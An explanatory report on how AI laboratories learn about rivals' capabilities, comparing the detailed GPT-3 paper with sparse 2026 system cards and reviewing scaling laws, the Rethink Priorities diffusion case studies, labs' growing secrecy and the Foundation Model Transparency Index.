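# How publication and secrecy affect what AI groups know about their rivals' capabilities

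## What can one AI group learn about another, and from what?

The companies that build the largest AI models compete for customers, staff and investment, and each wants to know what the others can do. Until about 2022, they could learn much of this from research papers, in which leading groups published a model's size, training data and test results. A competent rival could use these details to estimate roughly what it would take to build something similar. In 2026, the leading companies publish long safety documents and tables of test scores, but they disclose very little about how they trained their models and keep some of the strongest ones for internal use. Governments and outside forecasters rely on much of the same material, so the change affects them too.

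A frontier laboratory is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability measured at the time. Capability means what a system can do, as shown by tests or ordinary use. Method means the architecture, data and training procedure behind it. Outsiders can easily learn a system's capability without learning its method. For example, anyone with a subscription can watch a model write a working program, but they will learn almost nothing about how its developer trained it.

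### What the GPT-3 paper told its readers

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that writes answers, translations or code by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. OpenAI announced it in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes it so fully that readers can also use the paper to look up terms.

The model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (also called weights). OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper also gives the model's layout, 96 layers that are each 12,288 units wide, and its training settings. The model processed 3.2 million tokens between adjustments to its parameters, and the learning rate, which scales each adjustment, was 0.00006.

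Another table breaks down the training mix: 60% filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 22% a second collection of web pages, 8% each from two collections of books, and 3% Wikipedia. The model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the Common Crawl text. Brown and colleagues also reported that a bug in their filtering had left some overlap between the training data and the tests, and that retraining would have cost too much.

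Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3's training compute was about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which a reader could also calculate from the parameter and token counts.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test such a formula, and Brown and colleagues found that it held with only small deviations over another hundredfold increase in compute. This may have been the paper's most valuable finding for a competitor, because it gave some idea of how well a still larger model would perform.

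The GPT-3 paper described the book collections only as "internet-based". OpenAI did not release the trained weights, so outsiders could use GPT-3 only by sending text to OpenAI's computers. Rivals also did not learn about GPT-3 immediately. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of Rethink Priorities case studies with information up to November 2022, estimates that OpenAI could have published the paper about four months earlier.

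### What a 2026 system card tells its readers

A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a new model, mostly about tests of its safety and abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Less than one page covers training data and process. In that section, Anthropic lists a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models generated), says it filtered out duplicates, and spends several sentences on how its web crawler treats website owners. There is no parameter count, token count, compute figure or architecture.

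OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no more detail. In its two short paragraphs on training, OpenAI says it used diverse, filtered data and then reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward, to make the model reason before it answers. The same is true of OpenAI's other reasoning models, so a rival learns almost nothing specific to Astra. The most recent cards are similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new card, found in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the training section of Anthropic's November 2026 card was not meaningfully different from earlier ones.

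The European Union's AI Act gives rivals a little more information by requiring a public summary of training content. The form has three boxes for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the top box in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as did Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The middle box, where GPT-3 would fall, spans a factor of ten thousand, and the top one has no upper limit. A careful competitor can still learn a few details from the summaries. OpenAI stated that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, and that it had used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data. Anthropic stated that some of its synthetic data came from models of its own that are not on the market.

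A reader in 2026 does much better on capability. Anthropic's card has about forty pages of results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The questions in a public benchmark are published and can end up in training data, while the makers of a private benchmark withhold theirs from developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic computes its own variant from internal results and put Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, with an uncertainty range of about 158 to 169, against 160.73 for Claude Opus 5. The two models' ranges overlap almost entirely, so their ranking is uncertain. Anthropic also cautioned that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an in-house version of the index among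 the contents of OpenAI's latest card, and the two companies' figures are presumably not directly comparable either.

### Five things a rival may want to know

A competitor may want to know whether a result is possible, how capable the system behind it is, how its makers built it, what models they have trained but not released, and what they will have next. Each of these questions requires different evidence, and a laboratory can disclose some of this information and withhold the rest.

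The easiest thing to learn about a rival's result is that it is possible, and a company with a product to sell can hardly hide this. Knowing it can also matter a great deal. Rethink Priorities judged that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models, ahead of sponsored computing power and free software tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but they seemed to lack the insight of how useful such a model would be and how predictably it would improve with size. This is one analyst's reading of nine cases, but it would explain why rivals with ample means had not already built such a model.

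An AI group can learn how strong a rival's system is by reading the published scores or by buying access and running its own tests. OpenAI did both for *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, which compares Astra's results with those of Anthropic's and Google's models. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and reported 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.4% for Astra. When Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked a question, OpenAI used an answer from the older Opus 5. The 58.1% is therefore a score for the product with its safeguards on, and the underlying model may be better.

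Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that comparisons can also mislead because laboratories often test different things and, even on the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI used the official settings for the Claude models, while Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for its own card. The figures in the two documents therefore come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

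Secrecy most limits what rivals can learn about how a model was built. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Rivals can then count the parameters, study the architecture and run the model themselves, though the developer may still withhold the data and training code. A closed model is available only through a paid service or inside the company. All eight models that TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as new releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba between 9 and 18 November are closed. Baidu, however, published the weights of a lower-cost model at about that time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-3 was also closed, but readers in 2020 had most of the method used to build it.

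An internal model is one that its developer has trained, and may be using, but has not released. Rivals cannot test it, so they mostly depend on what the developer discloses. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report mentions an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that the company has no plan to release. By November there were two more. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of a "Model 3" and that a "Model 4" exists inside the company. It also says that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version on sale. In that case, a competitor who buys the product and tests it thoroughly will measure something weaker than what Anthropic has.

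Evaluators can know more about an AI group's models than its rivals do. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with a researcher and ten working days of access. METR also used another source that it could not disclose. The public gets an edited version of such material. In a risk report on its earlier Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said it blacked out text that either might help people misuse the models or was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify disclosing.

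Outsiders have the most trouble learning what a group will have next, and they mostly extrapolate. Extrapolation can go wrong even with good data. Anthropic's own index rose along a fairly straight line until Mythos Preview, which landed well above it, so a forecast based only on the earlier line would have been too low. Later models have also stayed above the line, and Anthropic interprets this as a single jump, after which the old pace resumed.

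Physical traces help somewhat, because a company cannot train a very large model without very many chips. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 of these chips (GPUs) at its Stargate site in Texas. To estimate the training compute, a rival would also need to know the chips' speed, the length of the run and the share of that time the chips spent doing useful work. Company accounts put a rough bound on spending, and more of them may soon be available. Mowshowitz's weekly survey *AI #195* noted Anthropic's stock-market flotation on 19 November 2026.

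Employees who change jobs or share information are the only source that could cover everything at once, but an outsider can seldom check what they know or what they passed on. The table shows what each source is useful for. Its entries are rough judgements about 2026 unless they list another year.

| Source | Is the result possible? | How strong is the system? | How did they build it? | What is unreleased? | What comes next? |
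|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and system cards | Yes | Yes, on the developer's choice of tests | Mostly in 2020, hardly at all in 2026 | Only what the developer admits | Little |
| Code and weights | Yes | Yes, by direct testing | Size and architecture, often not the data | No | No |
| Benchmark scores | Yes | Yes, if the settings match | No | Rarely | By extending the trend |
| Use of the product | Yes | Yes, with safeguards on | Hints | No | No |
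| People | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Physical and financial traces | No | Weakly | Scale of computing only | Hints of a large run | Scale of the next run |

### How a capability spreads

A group can know about a rival's system without having one that equals it. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, a method or a trained model from one group to others. Rethink Priorities distinguishes four ways it happens.

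- Open publication: the original developer makes the model, data, code or idea public, or allows someone else to. BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's kind that anyone could download in 2022, spread in this way.
- Replication: another group trains a model from scratch with the same architecture and gets within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, was the first successful attempt to do this with GPT-3.
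- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and ends up with something as good or better. Most of the early GPT-3-like models came about like this.
- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same idea or result independently.

How much time a laboratory gains by secrecy depends on how soon a competitor would make the same discovery anyway. Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to either discover the scaling laws or build a model with GPT-3's capabilities, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. This estimate can't be checked directly.

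The scheme dates from a time when papers were fairly open, and it fits closed models less well. Suppose a group sees a rival's product do something new and works out its own way to do it. This is hardly an independent discovery, since the group already knew it could be done, but it is not quite incremental research either, because the group had no published method to change. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has no obvious place in the scheme. Rethink Priorities also left out leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have mattered up to then.

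The capability lag is the time between one group first reaching a measured level of capability and another group reaching it, however the capability spread. Researchers usually have to estimate the lag from release dates, which can make it seem longer or shorter than it was, because either group may have had the capability in-house for months before releasing anything.

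## How well could groups judge rivals when papers were open?

In 2020, anyone who read the GPT-3 paper could work out in a minute how much computing OpenAI had used to train the model. An earlier OpenAI paper had given formulas for how accurately a model of a given size should predict text. Rivals therefore knew a good deal about scale and method, but much less about how useful such a model would be. Some of the published advice was also wrong, and rivals could learn nothing from the papers about models that a competitor had finished but not yet announced.

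### Estimating the compute

The compute estimate takes one multiplication. When a language model reads a token and predicts the next one, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. Each training token therefore costs about six operations per parameter. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute:

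C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, that is 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues), which OpenAI published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues used the same method and got 3.14 × 10²³ operations, using a more exact parameter count of about 174.6 billion. The method leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, but this typically accounts for less than 10% of the total computation. A rival could therefore trust the result to within about a tenth, if OpenAI had reported the parameter and token counts correctly.

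### Estimating the error

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which indicates how good the model is more directly than compute does. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A loss of 2.0 is about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

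L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + D₀/D]^b

The fit gave a = 0.076, b = 0.103, N₀ = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D₀ = 1.8 × 10¹³. For GPT-3's size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.66. A simpler formula in the same paper, which uses only compute and assumes the developer allocates it well, gives about 1.76. A careful reader could have predicted GPT-3's loss to within about 0.1 before OpenAI announced the model, even though it was more than 100 times larger than any in the fit.

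Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published DeepMind's version. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and used a formula that is easier to interpret:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training.

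The constants DeepMind printed were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), written for Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a figure in DeepMind's paper and fitted the formula again. It found that DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed. The table gives the three sets of constants and what each implies for GPT-3.

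| | As printed in 2022 | Before rounding | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| GPT-3's predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Part due to limited size | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Part due to limited data | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

(These losses are not comparable with the 1.66 from the earlier formula, since the two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently.)

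A rival who only wanted to know GPT-3's loss would hardly have noticed the mistake, because all three versions of the formula give about 2.0. The versions differ on how much more data would have helped, which a rival planning its own model needed to know. At the scale of DeepMind's own model, the constants before rounding imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's two other methods and Epoch's refit all imply about 20. Still, outsiders could find the error from a published figure and from comments in the paper's source file, which would have been impossible if the formula had not been published.

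### How the first scaling law misled its readers

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train it on more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the amount of compute, and the amount of data only in proportion to C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, this means a model about 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about C^0.5, so the same increase in compute would make each about ten times larger.

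Brown and colleagues at OpenAI explained that the company's earlier analysis had led them to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. Other developers then copied GPT-3's setup, and most of them also used about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size. In the table below, the sizes and token counts are from Hoffmann and colleagues, the compute is calculated with the 6ND rule, and the losses are from Epoch's refit. The losses are rough because the formula is applied well beyond the models used to fit it and ignores differences in the training text.

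| Model and developer | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.01 |
| Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.01 |
| Gopher, DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
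| Chinchilla, DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 |

By this estimate, Microsoft and Nvidia used almost three times GPT-3's compute and lowered the loss by only about 0.01. DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the new advice. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained with roughly the same compute, but it did better on a wide range of tests.

Researchers still give somewhat different reasons for the first law's mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule for the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. A model does best if the rate finishes falling when the training data runs out. OpenAI had used the same schedule for all its runs and measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. This would distort results more at small budgets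 than at large ones, and make the ideal model size seem to grow too fast. OpenAI's team had considered the schedule and found that it made little difference to fully trained models.

Later work points more to how OpenAI counted parameters. It left out the ones that store the vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. These are a tiny share of the total in a large model, but can be nearly all of it in a small one. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), OpenAI's method would count 0.33 million parameters in a model with 5.2 million, and 826 million in one with 902 million. The larger model is about 174 times the size of the smaller one, but OpenAI's method would make it about 2,500 times as large. A law fitted to such counts will exaggerate how fast models should grow. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024)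 also attributes much of the gap to this counting method, combined with the small models that OpenAI used. DeepMind's recommendation has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it after testing how sensitive it is to changes in the analysis.

The wrong advice also affected how much compute rivals would have expected to need. Rethink Priorities estimated that DeepMind's scaling law cut the compute needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by a factor of about three, and DeepMind's formula as printed gives the same result. With Epoch's corrected constants, though, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens would match GPT-3's predicted loss at about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction by a factor of only about 1.6. So a group that read every relevant paper in 2021 would have overestimated the compute needed to match GPT-3, and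 one that relied on the 2022 formula would probably have underestimated it.

Rivals could infer little about a model's particular abilities even from a correct prediction of its loss. Relying on what it had learned in training, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA but only 29.9% on Natural Questions, though both test general knowledge. A rival could not have predicted this gap from GPT-3's loss alone. Likewise, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.03, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Rivals could learn how much a lower loss improved a model's abilities only from published test results or by trying the model.

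### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities are the most detailed account of what other groups did with this information. He studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were GPT-3-like by his definition, meaning that they predict text, use all their parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. The other two were clearly weaker, but he found them interesting for other reasons. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, worked mainly from public sources and consulted around 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

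Cottier found that it took seven months after GPT-3's publication in May 2020 for anyone to produce a better model, DeepMind's Gopher. Meta released its replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months. It was the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could get, though researchers had to apply to Meta for them. Calling it equally good is generous, since it was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, and Cottier admits that his 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. As late as November 2022, he was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

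His cost estimates show why a published method did not lead to quick copies. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

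OpenAI had published GPT-3's compute almost exactly, but the cost of the final training run is still uncertain by a factor of more than six. Part of the fall in cost came from better chips, since the type Meta used can be up to six times more efficient than OpenAI's. Cottier also credits published insights and free software.

He ranks access to compute as the main obstacle for groups that wanted such a model, followed by engineering expertise. The two can partly replace each other. He thinks that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and equipment to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a developer could afford more failed attempts and would need only about four people, with two years' experience of training large models between them. A lack of compute limited EleutherAI, an independent research collective. It had GPT-3's published settings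 and free use of a cloud company's chips, but it could not get enough chips and stopped at a model with 20 billion parameters.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the thing that helped other groups most, ahead of the published technical details. He estimates that knowing all of a model's training settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it (range 1% to 20%), and that GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by about two weeks, probably because Meta had more staff and money.

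Some of these figures are better supported than others. Publication dates, benchmark scores and Gopher's training date come from documents. The dollar amounts are calculated from uncertain inputs, and the rankings and time savings are Cottier's judgement, informed by interviews. Cottier warns on the cover sheet of his database that it is incomplete and that its sources may not be the most reliable available. There are few cases, all involving the same kind of model, so one more could change the rankings.

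### Why DeepMind and Google did not get there first

The obstacles that held back EleutherAI hardly applied to DeepMind and Google. Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, judged that they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 was worth building. Yet OpenAI had published its scaling law in January 2020, so anyone could read its prediction that models would keep improving as they grew. If Cottier is right, reading about the law was not enough to convince people with large budgets, who had to see GPT-3 succeed first.

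He has some direct evidence for this. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Gopher team, told him that DeepMind had started to scale up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had led competitors to scale up about a year sooner. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 in a deliberately dull style and without its usual blog post, and for about seven weeks few people searched for the model. Public interest rose sharply in mid-July, when early users began to post examples of GPT-3 writing working code. The paper had already reported the model's size, method and test scores, but the demonstrations were much easier to appreciate.

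Another plausible explanation is that managers at Google may have understood the scaling law but preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but that she did not think it had surprised leading researchers. She said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Cottier himself thinks GPT-3 came early mostly because OpenAI was willing to spend so much on one model. With only a few interviews as evidence, it is hard to tell whether Google's managers doubted the scaling law or had other priorities.

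This uncertainty carries over to Cottier's six-month estimate of how long another group would have taken to get there without OpenAI's papers. He first estimated when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's scale. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, the upper end of the trend to July 2020, and the remark about a year's acceleration to May 2021. Weighting these dates 30%, 50% and 20% put GPT-3 about 11 months ahead of expectations. He then reduced this to six months, partly because of Turc's comments and partly because leading developers had already become more interested in language models. The trend data were measured, but Cottier chose the weights and made the final reduction by intuition. Six months is therefore best read as an informed guess, and his wide 90% interval of 1 to 18 months seems appropriate.

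### What laboratories held back even then

Laboratories withheld some of their work in this period and delayed publishing some of the rest. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it was worried about misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. In August, two graduate students at Brown University had already released their own replication of the full-size model, using computing power that Google provided for free. The paper had given outsiders enough of the method to do this, so withholding the weights delayed them by a few months at most.

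GPT-3 cost far more to copy, and OpenAI also kept it secret for a while. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training it in October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared. He allows three months for testing and writing, which leaves a four-month delay. A senior OpenAI employee confirmed to the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back for months, and described the strain of waiting when a rival might publish first. OpenAI evidently could not tell how close its competitors were, even though most of them published their results at the time.

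DeepMind waited longer with Gopher. It trained the model in November and December 2020 and published the paper in December 2021. Rethink Priorities puts the delay at nine months, after making the same three-month allowance. This estimate is more certain than the one for GPT-3 because DeepMind later disclosed the training dates. Both groups seem to have delayed publication partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

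The delays also change how large OpenAI's lead appears. Cottier's figure of seven months is the time from the publication of GPT-3 to the completion of Gopher. The two publications were 19 months apart, and the two training runs ended about 14 months apart, if his guess that GPT-3's ended in October 2019 is right. In the autumn of 2021, a competitor who relied on papers would have concluded that DeepMind had nothing to match GPT-3, although DeepMind had finished a better model most of a year earlier.

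## When and why did laboratories stop publishing details?

OpenAI and DeepMind kept GPT-3 and Gopher secret for months, but then published detailed papers on them. In early 2023, OpenAI and Google both became more secretive. Google told its AI researchers in February to hold off sharing their work, and in March OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data and compute. Meta continued to publish such figures into 2024. All three companies still publish test scores, so rivals have mainly lost information about methods. Commercial rivalry explains this better than fear of misuse or lawsuits, although the motives overlap.

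### OpenAI, from its Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI had said years earlier, in its Charter of spring 2018, that it expected to publish less. Clark (2018), who then worked for OpenAI, described this short statement of principles as recently published in his written testimony to the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018. In it, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter did not mention commercial reasons, and OpenAI was then a non-profit organisation with almost nothing to sell.

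Five years later, OpenAI also gave competition as a reason. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the model was built in a few lines. GPT-4 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token and then adjusted using people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI said it would give no further details of the architecture (including the size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, because of competition and the safety implications of such models. It planned to share more with some outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

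OpenAI did not say in the report which reason mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that month that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, and that safety would become more important as models improved.

Epoch AI could later recover data from a figure in DeepMind's scaling paper, but OpenAI's equivalent chart reveals much less. Its horizontal axis shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the losses are for predicting OpenAI's private code. OpenAI also gave the form of its scaling law, L(C) = aC^b + c, but not the values of a, b and c. A rival could learn from this that larger models were still improving predictably, but could not apply the 6ND rule because OpenAI had published neither the parameter count nor the token count.

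OpenAI disclosed much more about what GPT-4 could do. The model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU it got 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported some poor results, such as GPT-4 solving only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode. For the exams, the company checked which questions had appeared in the training data, ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. A competitor in March 2023 therefore had a fairly good idea of GPT-4's strength, and could buy access to check it.

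### Google and DeepMind

In February 2023, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. Google's researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and they had invented the transformer, which OpenAI used in all its GPT models. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report, connects Dean's decision with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT three months earlier.

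Google's reports also became less detailed at about the same time. In a 2022 paper, the company reported that its language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. In May 2023, it withheld the size and architecture of PaLM's successor, PaLM 2.

Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023, and two years later the *Financial Times* reported much stricter publication rules at the combined laboratory. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that under these rules researchers needed several approvals to publish, and managers could hold certain papers back for six months.

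ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including those with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and those in which Gemini compared badly with competitors. DeepMind also stopped some research on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* specifically mentions OpenAI's models.

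DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed, but said it still shared a lot of research and was balancing this against its competitive interests. All these accounts come from one newspaper report with largely anonymous sources, so the existence of stricter rules is better established than the reasons for blocking any particular paper. A six-month embargo is not very long by DeepMind's standards. Rethink Priorities estimated that it had delayed the Gopher paper by nine months. The bigger change is that DeepMind never publishes some of its work. One researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish kills a research career, and some people left DeepMind over it.

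### Meta

Meta kept publishing for longer than the other large American developers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta's largest model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the 6ND rule to the parameter and token counts gives the same compute figure. Anyone could also download the model's weights.

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but no longer wrote up its method in full. It published no technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out. A year later, it replaced Llama 4 as its flagship with Muse Spark and kept the weights private, so rivals could no longer examine its best model directly.

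### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

These episodes could be a biased sample, because journalists notice when a famous laboratory becomes more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader measure. It is the third edition of a survey by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can build many products on. The researchers assess one flagship model per company and award one point for each of 100 items on which the company discloses enough.

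In the 2025 edition, 34 of the items concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers score every item independently, then settle their disagreements, which arose in about 11% of cases in 2025. Companies can then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

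The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes Rishi Bommasani, a project leader, saying that companies were becoming less transparent. Yet the average rose by 21 points the next year. A change of procedure had a lot to do with this. The researchers had searched for public information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies used these to disclose information for the first time.

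The lower scores in 2025 also can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because the researchers rewrote the list. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same. Many also became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

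The researchers also scored a different set of companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the index for the first time, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the apparent fall. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of those approached agreed to submit a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled the missing reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and may have missed information that the companies would have provided.

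Some of the decline is still real. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only 2 to 6 points under the same new list. (Wan and colleagues give 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 31 fits their average.) In a few cases, a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported its flagship's training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but it gave no figure for the next one. The project's website still presents the December 2025 edition as the latest, so 2026 models have no comparable scores.

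A rival can learn more from the individual items than from the totals. The table gives the percentage of items that selected companies satisfied in several categories.

| Category | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | DeepSeek (R1) | IBM (Granite 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | 8 | 25 | 33 | 17 | 100 |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
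| Compute | 0 | 0 | 11 | 44 | 100 |
| Size, architecture and origins of the model | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Capabilities | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
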